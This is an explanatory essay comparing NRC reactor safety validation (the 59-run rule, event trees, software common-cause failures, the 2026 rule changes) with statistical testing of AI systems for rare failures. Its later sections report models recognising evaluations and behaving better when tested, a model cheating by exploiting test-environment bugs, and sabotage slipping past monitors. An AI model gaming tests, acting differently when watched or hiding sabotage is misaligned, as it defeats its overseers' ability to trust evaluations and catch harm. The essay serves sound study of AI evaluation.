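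The Washington appeals court had already considered part of this argument in a 1979 case about a plant in Indiana. It accepted that a huge investment might sometimes create pressure to grant a license, but said judges could not turn this tendency into "a presumption of infidelity to duty." The NRC argues, and repeated in the Oyster Creek decision, that hearings are only one check. Its staff reviews every application in full, including issues that opponents never raise or raise too late, and keeps inspecting plants after licensing.

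The court answered an accusation of bad faith, but the note's main complaint was about procedure, and a procedure can hide mistakes even when officials are honest. At Oyster Creek, the groups tried to argue that the required thickness was too low. A study by Sandia National Laboratories had used a less generous assumption than General Electric's about how much load the curved steel could bear, so the groups wanted the minimum raised from 0.736 inch to about 0.844, which the thinnest average, 0.800, would have failed. The board refused to hear the argument because General Electric's assumption had been public for years and the groups should have challenged it earlier.

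The shell was probably strong enough. Even with its less generous assumption, Sandia calculated that the shell could bear 2.15 times the expected stress, because most of it was thicker than the worst area. But the board later suggested that the NRC ask Sandia to check whether test data supported General Electric's figure, which suggests the matter wasn't settled. Setting a 95 percent confidence level would not have solved this problem, because the groups could have demanded stronger proof that the shell met the limit but still could not have questioned the limit itself.

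## How reactor models are validated and risks calculated

Engineers have to calculate how hot a power plant's fuel would get if its largest cooling pipe broke, because no owner will deliberately break the pipe to measure the temperature. They use an accident model, the computer codes and assumptions that predict how a reactor behaves in an accident. A finding of reasonable assurance can therefore be no more reliable than the model it depends on.

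### A broken pipe

Most commercial reactors are cooled by water under high pressure. Their fuel is uranium pellets inside thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. If a large pipe breaks, much of the water turns to steam and rushes out within about a minute. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, at first about 6 percent of the reactor's full power. Emergency pumps and tanks must get new water to the fuel before the cladding overheats.

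Section 50.46 of the NRC's regulations requires a reactor's owner to analyze loss-of-coolant accidents. The analysis must cover pipe breaks of many sizes, up to one that cuts the largest pipe in two and lets water pour from both ends. The calculated temperature of the cladding may not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C). The rule also limits how much of the cladding may oxidize and how much hydrogen may form, and it requires the core to keep a shape that water can cool.

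The temperature limit exists because hot steam reacts with the zirconium in the cladding tubes. The reaction gives off heat, which speeds it up. It also makes the metal brittle, so the tubes could shatter when cold water reached them. Researchers learned this by heating pieces of cladding in steam, cooling them suddenly and testing their strength.

Cladding temperature is like a surrogate endpoint in drug law. It stands in for the escape of radioactive material, and it may predict an escape less well when the fuel changes. Fuel that stays in a reactor longer can crumble, and fragments may then escape through a burst tube that never reached 2,200°F. In July 2026, the NRC proposed *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a package of changes that would open the way to more highly enriched fuel and add requirements on such fragments.

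When regulators adopted the limit in the 1970s, they also told owners to use deliberately pessimistic models. For example, owners had to assume that the fuel gave off 20 percent more heat after shutdown than in the standard estimate. Since 1988, owners have been allowed to use a realistic model instead, but they must estimate its uncertainty and show a high probability that the plant stays within the limits. Under NRC guidance, 95 percent is high enough.

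### Testing the codes

Engineers validate a reactor model by checking its predictions against measurements they did not use to build it. They start with parts of the problem, for instance by flooding a bundle of electrically heated rods and recording how fast each one cools. They then test whole systems, because parts can behave differently when combined.

Whole-system tests have produced surprises. In small-scale experiments in Idaho in 1970, steam swept most of the emergency water out through the break before it could reach the simulated core. Reactor manufacturers objected that the apparatus was too small and simple to represent a real plant. After long hearings, regulators adopted a pessimistic method that required owners to assume that water injected early in the accident was lost.

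The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) facility, also in Idaho, was more realistic. It was a working 50-megawatt reactor, with about one-sixtieth of the power of a commercial plant. Between 1978 and 1985, its operators opened fast valves to imitate broken pipes, then compared the results with predictions engineers had made beforehand. In the first large-break test with nuclear fuel, the cladding stayed far below 2,200°F, and water cooled the rods again within seconds, sooner than the codes had predicted.

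That result was reassuring about the reactor but less so about the codes, which had missed something even though the error was on the safe side. The rods in a commercial plant also might not cool as quickly, because the thermometers on the outside of the LOFT rods could have acted like cooling fins and lowered the temperatures they measured. Researchers ran separate experiments to check.

The small size of test facilities was a further difficulty. A pipe with a tenth of the diameter has ten times as much wall for each gallon of water, so it exchanges heat with its surroundings much faster. LOFT's core was also only about half as tall as a commercial one, which changed how long water took to rise through it. Because no small facility can match a large plant in every respect, engineers compare the codes' predictions with results from facilities of several sizes and check whether the errors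 grow with scale. One German facility used a full-size reactor vessel and injected steam in place of a nuclear core.

Good results in all of these tests justify trusting a code under similar conditions, but its predictions for a different coolant or a new kind of fuel need separate evidence.

### The 59-run rule

A realistic model has many inputs that nobody knows exactly, such as how fast water leaves the break and how well steam carries heat away. An engineer can give each input a probability distribution, draw a value for each at random, run the model and record the highest cladding temperature. Repeating this shows how much the temperature varies, but a single run once took days of computer time, so engineers needed to know the smallest number of runs that would be enough.

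Suppose that fewer than 95 percent of possible cases stay below the limit. Each random run then has less than a 0.95 chance of staying below it, and the chance that *n* independent runs all do so is less than 0.95ⁿ. To keep that chance under 5 percent, the engineer needs

0.95ⁿ < 0.05, or *n* > ln 0.05/ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

The smallest number of runs that meets this standard is 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048, which is below 0.05. If all 59 runs stay below the limit, the engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of cases do. The method is based on work by the statistician Samuel Wilks in the 1940s. The required number of runs doesn't depend on the shape of the temperature distribution or on whether the model has five uncertain inputs or 500.

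With so few runs, good plants often fail the test. If 98 percent of a plant's cases stay below the limit, all 59 runs will do so only about 30 percent of the time. An owner can improve those odds by deciding in advance to make 93 runs and allow one to exceed the limit. This gives the same confidence, and the same plant passes about 44 percent of the time.

The rule depends on several assumptions.

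The draws must be independent, and the input distributions must be right. If an engineer sets too narrow a range for the flow through the break, the "95 percent of cases" will leave out conditions that could occur.

If the model calculates temperatures 150°F too low, a run that gives 2,100°F should have given 2,250°F. Making 59,000 runs instead of 59 would repeat the same error, which only experiments can reveal.

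As with drug trials, nobody may report only the best of several attempts. If only 94 percent of cases stay below the limit, the plant should fail. One set of 59 runs would have a 2.6 percent chance of passing it anyway, and the best of ten sets would have about a 23 percent chance.

Even when all of this holds, the rule allows one case in 20 to exceed the limit by any amount. That is tolerable for large pipe breaks because they are rare. If a reactor has such a break once in 100,000 years, and 5 percent of breaks overheat the cladding, overheating from this cause happens once in 2 million years. A 5 percent failure rate would be far too high for a system that faced its hazard every day. The engineer would need 2,995 runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that 99.9 percent of cases stay below the limit.

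The 95 percent figure is part of this calculation, not a definition of reasonable assurance. In the Oyster Creek case, the Commission refused to tie reasonable assurance to any percentage.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

The pipe-break analysis shows whether a plant would survive a particular accident. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often accidents of all kinds would damage the core. Its basic tool is the event tree, which starts with something going wrong and branches at each point where a safety measure could work or fail.

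In a hypothetical plant, a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Two emergency pumps are then supposed to start, and either one can keep the core cool. Each fails one time in 100, so if the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. Some hours later the water tank runs low, and operators must switch the pumps to draw water from the floor of the building, which they fail to do one time in 500.

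| Pumps | Switch | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Succeeds | Core stays cool | 0.001 × 0.9999 × 0.998 ≈ 998 in a million |
| At least one works | Fails | Core damage | 0.001 × 0.9999 × 0.002 ≈ 2.0 in a million |
| Both fail | Not reached | Core damage | 0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.1 in a million |

Small pipe breaks therefore damage this core about 2.1 times in a million years. A real assessment also covers fires, floods, power failures and many other events, and adds up the results of thousands of such paths.

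The NRC's usual benchmark for the total, the core-damage frequency, is once in 10,000 years for each reactor. It derives from safety goals the Commission adopted in 1986, one of which is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Americans' yearly risk of dying in an accident was then about 1 in 2,000, so the goal limits the added risk to about 1 in 2 million a year. The core-damage benchmark is stricter than it may look, because most core damage would not kill anyone outside the plant if the containment held. But if all of the roughly 95 reactors in the United States only just met the benchmark, one of them would suffer core damage about once a century.

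Operating experience can't confirm that a plant meets the benchmark. By the same reasoning as in the 59-run rule, it would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage to show with 95 percent confidence that the frequency is below one in 10,000 per year. The whole US fleet would need more than 300 years to accumulate that much experience. PRA instead estimates the frequency by multiplying the frequencies of smaller failures, which engineers can count, but the accuracy of the result depends on whether the tree combines those failures correctly.

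### Missing branches, shared causes and human error

An event tree contains only the accidents that analysts thought of. Adding a missing path can only raise the total risk, so an incomplete assessment makes a plant look safer than it is. The tsunami that flooded Fukushima's backup generators in 2011 was far higher than the plant's designers had allowed for. In a draft guide on choosing which events to analyze, the NRC tells applicants to consider every source of radiation at the plant, every internal and external hazard, and every operating state. Such a checklist helps, but it cannot show that the list of accidents is complete.

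The assumption that failures are independent is just as unreliable. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor, although they had separate pumps. Suppose that 5 percent of pump failures in the invented plant have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a bad batch of oil. The chance that both fail then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000. A third pump of the same kind would make total failure 100 times less likely if failures were independent, but it would barely reduce the chance that bad oil disables them all.

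Human error is even harder to estimate. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times, but operators rarely face a real emergency, and they know when they are in a simulator. If the operators in the example failed to make the switch one time in 50 instead of one in 500, core damage would happen almost ten times as often. Operators can also cause harm by taking the wrong action. At Three Mile Island in 1979, they cut back the emergency water because their instruments made them think the reactor had too much.

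The NRC's *Content of Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Information* (2026), guidance for staff who review construction permits for water-cooled reactors, has applicants address three kinds of uncertainty. Parametric uncertainty is about input values, such as how often a pump fails. Modeling uncertainty is about whether the event and fault trees and the physics are right, and completeness uncertainty is about what the assessment leaves out. Wider error bars can represent parametric uncertainty, but they do little to account for an accident that nobody imagined.

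For this reason the guidance tells staff to combine PRA with traditional engineering analysis and not to make it the sole basis for their findings. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) argues for developing risk figures and giving them a larger role, but concedes that they can't provide reasonable assurance without other safety limits.

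PRA is more dependable as a guide to where a plant is weak. In the table, 95 percent of the core damage risk comes from operators failing to make the switch, so automating that step would help much more than buying better pumps. That conclusion holds despite large errors in the numbers. It also holds when the pumps can fail from a common cause, though their part of the risk then rises from 5 percent to about 23 percent. The NRC uses such results to focus its reviews on the parts of a design that contribute most to safety.

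### Control software

A pump fails because its parts wear out or break, and engineers can count the failures of thousands of similar pumps. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails when it encounters a situation that its programmers handled wrongly, and it will fail in the same way every time that situation recurs. The probability of failure is the probability of encountering such a situation, and nobody can calculate that for an undiscovered flaw.

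Tests can put an upper limit on the probability of failure, but only for situations like those in the tests. If a shutdown program handles 30,000 randomly chosen simulated emergencies without failing, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it would fail in fewer than one in 10,000 emergencies drawn in the same way. A real emergency with an odd combination of sensor readings may not resemble any of the simulated ones. NRC guidance therefore does not accept a numerical reliability target as the only proof that a safety computer is reliable enough.

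Running the same program on four computers protects against a broken circuit in one of them, but a programming error could disable all four at once. A policy the Commission set in 1993, which the NRC still lists among those that apply to new water-cooled plants, requires applicants to assume that such a shared failure happens during each accident they analyze. If the failure would disable a safety function, the plant needs another way to perform that function, such as a hardwired circuit, which the same error is unlikely to affect. Operators also need independent displays and manual controls for critical functions. The Commission updated the policy in 2023 to let applicants use risk information when deciding how to deal with shared failures.

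The NRC also regulates how companies write the software. Developers must trace each safety requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and people who did not write the code must review it. These practices make errors less likely but do not provide an estimate of how likely errors are. An applicant may use testing to rule out a shared software failure if the device is simple enough to test every combination of inputs and every sequence of internal states. This is possible for some small logic devices but not for most programs.

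This approach is more cautious than putting a guess into an event tree. It works because a reactor usually has a simple safe action, shutting down and keeping the fuel cool, and because engineers can build a second device that does this without the software.

### Designs without a track record

Section 50.43(e) applies when a reactor differs significantly from the water-cooled designs that the NRC licensed before 1997. It also applies when a reactor uses simplified, passive or other innovative means to stay safe, such as relying on hot water rising and cool water sinking instead of emergency pumps.

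The applicant can satisfy the rule in two ways. The first is to show through analysis, tests, experience or a combination of them that each safety feature works and that the features do not interfere with one another. The applicant must then have enough data to assess its accident model over a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and accidents. The second is to test a prototype plant over a similar range. The NRC may impose extra conditions on the prototype, such as on its location, to protect the public during the tests.

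The demand for data makes validation a legal requirement. A company cannot answer doubts about a new safety feature with a calculation alone unless it has checked the calculation against experiments that cover the relevant conditions. Testing the features one at a time is also not enough, because a passive cooling system might work well until a second system releases gas that collects at the top of a pipe and blocks the flow.

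### The changes of 2026

Part 53, the alternative set of licensing rules, took effect on April 29, 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), the rules replace many requirements written for water-cooled reactors with broader safety criteria. In accidents the plant is designed for, someone at its boundary may not receive more than 25 rem of radiation in two hours, about 40 times what an average American receives in a year. For other accidents, the applicant must meet risk measures acceptable to the NRC and provide several layers of protection. The applicant may not rely on a single piece of engineering, human action or procedure.

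PRA matters more under Part 53 than under the older rules, which don't require one for a construction permit. The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, the proposal from which the rule developed, gave PRA a prominent role. The Commission had told its staff to drop a second version that largely kept the older approach. Part 53 keeps the substance of section 50.43(e), which requires applicants to demonstrate their safety features through analysis, tests, prototypes and operating experience. The ban on relying on a single measure sensibly guards against errors in the risk figures.

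Other changes follow from Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump directed the NRC on May 23, 2025, to revise its regulations wholesale. In October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule that lets applicants meet section 50.43(e) by citing an earlier authorization from the Department of Energy or the Department of War, which authorize their own demonstration reactors. The applicant must explain how that authorization satisfies the NRC's rules and address any changes in the design, its hazards or its site. Guidance on this route took effect on November 23, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

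Critics including the Union of Concerned Scientists feared that the route could bypass independent review, partly because some of the data may be classified. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC replied it would still review every application independently and had not lowered any requirement. Reusing good test data is reasonable, since its value as evidence doesn't depend on which agency paid for it. But finding flaws in someone else's experiment takes experienced reviewers, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most senior people.

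The order also directed the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks." The NRC responded in its July proposal by defining two classes of events. A plant must handle design-basis events under cautious assumptions and with equipment that meets strict quality rules. Beyond-design-basis events are rarer, and an applicant could analyze them more realistically and rely on ordinary equipment. Applicants could leave out events too unlikely to be credible, unless a specific regulation covers them, but would still have to analyze a large release of radioactive material.

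Current regulations don't specify how to choose design basis events, and reviewers have drawn on a list compiled for large water-cooled reactors. That list suits other designs poorly, so clearer criteria would be useful. The proposal leaves the numerical criteria to a draft guide, which would sort events mainly by how often they begin. The NRC chose this measure because estimating how often a whole chain of failures occurs would usually require a full risk assessment.

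The lower a frequency threshold is, the harder it is to support with operating data alone. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If a certain kind of pipe break has never happened in that time, engineers can be 95 percent confident only that it happens less often than about once in 6,700 reactor-years. To put the frequency below once in 100,000 reactor-years, they need a model of how pipes crack or the judgment of experts. New types of reactor have even shorter operating records.

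The result also depends on how engineers group events. Suppose the threshold were once in 10,000 years, and a type of leak happened once in 5,000 years. If an applicant counted leaks from ten different pipes as ten events, each would happen once in 50,000 years and fall below the threshold, although the plant would be no safer. The draft guide therefore covers grouping as well as frequency, and its rules on grouping may matter as much as the thresholds.

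The same proposal would change how the NRC oversees accident models. An owner now generally needs the NRC's approval to replace a method in its safety analysis, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. Under the proposed section 50.221, the NRC could instead approve an owner's program for checking models and estimating their uncertainty. The owner could then change methods within that program without seeking approval each time. The NRC argues that the present rule discourages owners from adopting better models. It also argues that, under the proposal, designers of new reactors, who often lack extensive experimental data at first, could improve their models as operating data came in. It cites FDA guidance on assessing the credibility of models as a precedent.

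A good program should catch most errors, and the NRC would require one tailored to each method. But a team can follow a sound procedure and still validate its code against the wrong experiments, and under the new arrangement the owner might use that code before any outside reviewer had looked at it. The risk is greatest for new designs because they have the fewest experiments that could expose a mistake.

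The thresholds and the modeling program are not yet law. According to *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Marlin, 2026), a post on a forum for nuclear workers, the comment period was to end on August 31, and a final rule was expected in December.

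## AI testing for rare failures held against the reactor standard

The NRC can accept a calculation about a pipe break that nobody has seen because engineers have checked their accident models against experiments. AI developers have no comparable way to predict when an AI system will fail. So to show that its model almost never leaks a customer's records or sabotages the code it is writing, a developer has to run the model many times and count the failures.

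### The rule of three

Suppose a model completes *n* test tasks without a failure. If its true chance of failing each task is *p*, and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The developer can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would make the clean record less than 5 percent likely:

e^(−*pn*) < 0.05, or *p* > ln 20/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

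The failure rate is therefore below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 59-run rule for reactor models rests on the same reasoning. After 300 clean tasks, the developer can claim a failure rate below 1 percent. To claim fewer than one failure in a million tasks, the developer needs about three million clean tasks.

Even a model that meets the claim will often fail this test. A model that fails once in two million tasks, half the claimed limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing three million without a failure. If the developer decides in advance to allow one failure, the test needs about 4.7 million tasks.

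A one-in-a-million failure rate may also be too high. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with that rate would fail about once a day if it answered a million queries a day. Suppose someone starts out thinking that every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* clean trials, she should put the chance that the next *n* are also clean at (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half. Three million clean tests would therefore give her about even odds of no failures in the first three days at a million queries a day.

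### The same limit in critical software

Engineers faced this limit long before chatbots existed. For life-critical systems, they have traditionally aimed for a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion on missions of one to ten hours. Showing by tests alone that a program fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

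Requirements of this kind prompted Littlewood and Strigini to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), according to their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. The 1993 paper observed that developers of the most critical software usually do not rigorously demonstrate that it meets its numerical targets. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

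Knowing something about the program's structure doesn't remove the problem. Engineers can have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote, but they would need an impractical amount of testing to show that the versions rarely fail together.

AI developers have the advantage of being able to run thousands of copies of a model at once. They can afford to run three million short conversations, but not three million programming projects that each take a week.

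### Inputs, repetition and updates

The rule of three works only if the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks the model will be given in use. Users choose those tasks, and attackers choose tasks meant to make it fail.

Small changes in the wording of a harmful request can greatly change how likely a model is to answer it. Angell and colleagues took 309 harmful requests and had another AI model reword each one 25 times, without asking it to make the requests more persuasive. They estimated how likely several small models were to give a harmful answer to each version. For one request, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about 5 in a trillion with the original wording to 1.5 in a thousand with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A tester who tried only the original would have underestimated the risk from the worst version by a factor of 300 million.

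Trying each request once is also not enough, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 313 requests. It answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when asked each one 10,000 times.

However, repetition does not make up for a narrow set of tasks. A developer could run 1,000 tasks 3,000 times each and report three million trials without a failure. If failure depends mostly on the task, the developer has effectively tested only 1,000 cases, and the rule of three shows only that fewer than 0.3 percent of tasks are dangerous. Failures also cluster after release because all copies of a model have the same flaws. A request that defeats one copy will probably defeat the others, much as one programming error can disable four reactor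 computers that run the same program.

Developers also update their models, and strictly speaking each update resets the count of clean trials to zero. In practice, evaluators rely on the new model's similarity to earlier ones. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low risk partly because it was an incremental improvement on a model METR had already assessed, with no critical changes to its architecture or training incentives. This is reasonable for abilities that change gradually, but a failure that happens once in a million tasks could become ten times as common after an update without visibly changing the model's average performance.

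### Evaluation awareness

A pump is as likely to fail during an inspection as on any other day. That may not be true of a language model, which can detect signs that a task is artificial. If it behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, it can pass many tests without providing much evidence of how it will behave in use.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can measure evaluation awareness by counting how often that reasoning mentions a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, did this with OpenAI in work published in September 2025. They compared an early and a late checkpoint (saved copies of a model) from one experimental training run. The rate rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo's head, Hobbhahn (2025).

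Newer figures vary widely. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo later found evaluation awareness in 43 percent of samples from a checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but in only 16 percent from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the trade publication Forkast. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have mentioned fewer of those it recognized. After testing early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo cited evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developer intends (Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*).

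A model's awareness that it is being tested is harder to measure when the model does not mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to leave a marker in its answers when it recognizes a test. They did this because earlier methods could not label each such case unless the model also talked about it.

Li and colleagues instead asked 12 models directly to judge which transcripts were tests in a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Across random pairs of one test and one real transcript, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like 76 percent of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, 89 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. In each family of commercial models, the newest did best. These results measure what models can do when asked, and they may not consider the question unprompted.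 About 11 percent of the variation in scores for the real transcripts came from which AI model had written the replies, so the measurement has its own biases.

Experiments that alter a model's internal activity provide evidence that awareness of being tested changes behavior. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention tests, the model became more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios built to tempt it, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). Hobbhahn similarly describes covert harmful behavior increasing when awareness was removed and decreasing when it was added. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) also concluded that awareness has already influenced alignment test results. They found that o3 and newer OpenAI models reasoned more about grading and oversight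 as training to improve their abilities continued. A critical reply, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, questions how they interpret their transcripts. In one, a model is answering a question from a test of situational awareness, so it has an obvious reason to think about its situation.

Other studies have found small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two. In one, only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1 percent between the settings compared. In the other, models' stated awareness of being evaluated had a limited effect on their behavior. These results are reassuring about common behavior. But if a model misbehaved in one real task in 1,000 and never in a test, the gap would be 0.1 percent. That is far too small to stand out in such a study, but it is 1,000 times the rate that a one-in-a-million claim allows.

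Evaluation awareness weakens the rule of three, but a developer could compensate by running more tests if the model recognizes tests at random. Suppose a model recognizes a random fraction *r* of *n* tests and never misbehaves on those. Only the other (1 − *r*)*n* tests can reveal a failure, so a one-in-a-million claim needs 3 million/(1 − *r*) clean trials. That is about 3.8 million if *r* is 20.6 percent and 15 million if *r* is 80 percent.

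But models are unlikely to recognize tests at random. An opportunity to steal a password or disable a monitor looks more like a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet does. If a model recognizes every test in which it would otherwise misbehave, no number of trials will expose it. A clean record would then be as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so under the odds calculation used for drug trials, it would not change the odds that the model is safe.

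### A measurement that depends on the scoring

Evaluators can struggle to measure even what a model does often. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, and the result depended on how it scored these attempts.

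| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. At Oyster Creek, the two sides agreed on what they were measuring but disagreed about where to measure the steel. Here the disagreement is about what counts as completing a task. If cheating counts as failure, the score measures how well the model works within the rules. A regulator worried about what the model could do if it ignored the rules might prefer to count at least some cheating as success.

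METR treated none of the figures as robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores from OpenAI, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

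METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI can detect overt misbehavior, it would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. METR adds that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection. This view is reasonable, but it leaves unclear whether a high or low rate of observed misbehavior is a good sign, whereas a reactor owner can be sure that less measured corrosion is a good sign.

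### Scaling laws and trends

A validated model of AI behavior would reduce the number of trials that developers need, as accident models do for reactors. The most successful candidates are scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's average error in predicting text to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI used smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, to predict GPT-4's final error on a body of code. The prediction was close, and OpenAI made it before training was complete, so it tested the scaling law on an unseen case.

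It was a test of an average, though, and a dangerous answer that appears once in a million responses has almost no effect on average error. Scaling laws for safety may also be unfavorable. Li and colleagues cite a study of four families of open models in which signs of evaluation awareness grew predictably with size. If that trend holds, larger models' test results will be harder to trust.

Trends over time are less exact. METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as on trend, with a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, but the interval around that estimate ran from 75 to 350 minutes, so the model could have been well above or below the trend. When METR used the trend to help assess GPT-5.6 Sol, it also relied on the assumption most in doubt, that the new model would follow the trend. Results from past models can indicate what the next one will probably be like, but they can't rule out that it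 is an exception.

### Extrapolating to the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a more direct way to predict rare failures. They estimate the probability that each query produces the bad behavior, rather than recording only whether the model fails. These probabilities are useful even when the model passes every test, because a query with a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer is more worrying than one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

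They then fit a pattern to the ten highest-risk queries in the test set and extrapolate from it. In this pattern, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of the worst probability by a constant factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one in 10⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the forecast is one in 10^4.5 for the worst query in 10,000 and one in 10^3.4, or about one in 2,400, for the worst in 100,000.

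Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested their forecasts on queries they had held back. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among up to 90,000. In most cases, the result was the probability that a Claude model would produce a specific dangerous sentence. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. When 900 queries were used to predict the worst result among 90,000, the share within a factor of ten was 86 percent.

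This is real validation, and the method clearly beat a simpler statistical forecast. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, since (1.7 − 0.72)/0.28 = 3.5. The largest extrapolation was only three orders of magnitude, whereas a developer might have to extrapolate from thousands of tests to billions of queries. The held-back queries came from the same source as the test queries, so the experiments did not show what happens when users behave differently from testers.

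Measuring the probabilities takes many samples if harmful answers are rare. Angell and colleagues instead sampled from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then corrected for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered version, each one counts as a thousandth of an answer. Their estimates matched brute-force counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also used 30 percent of their reworded requests to forecast the worst risk in the other 70 percent, and the forecasts followed the results closely. But rewordings of the same request could fall on both sides of the split, which made the unseen cases easier to predict. The method requires access to a model's weights, and the researchers tried it only on small open models answering single questions.

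Forecasts were worse for real user prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the Jones method to conversations that an automated filter had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

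They trace some of these errors to rare kinds of input. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to do something it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. If the model's responses to ordinary prompts can't be used to infer its responses to the rare kind, a formula fitted to the ordinary ones can't predict the failure. A reactor risk assessment has the same weakness when its event tree is missing a branch.

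Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. In two artificial settings this cut the squared error by factors of 14 and 60, and on the toxic prompts a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2. Engineers do something similar when they choose a simple reactor design partly because they can calculate how it will behave. But the researchers acknowledge that training a model against a risk score can lower the score without making the model safer. They also trained no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

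### Event trees for AI

Safety researchers have also proposed adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI. An analyst would list the steps that lead to a harm, estimate the probability of each and multiply the probabilities, as in the leaking pipe example.

An AI agent that does 10 million programming tasks a year and attempts sabotage in one task in a million would make ten attempts a year. If an automated monitor misses one attempt in 100, a human reviewer misses one in ten, and these failures are independent, sabotage would succeed 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, or once a century. But the attempts that get past the monitor are probably the best hidden. If the reviewer misses nine in ten of them, sabotage would succeed about once every 11 years.

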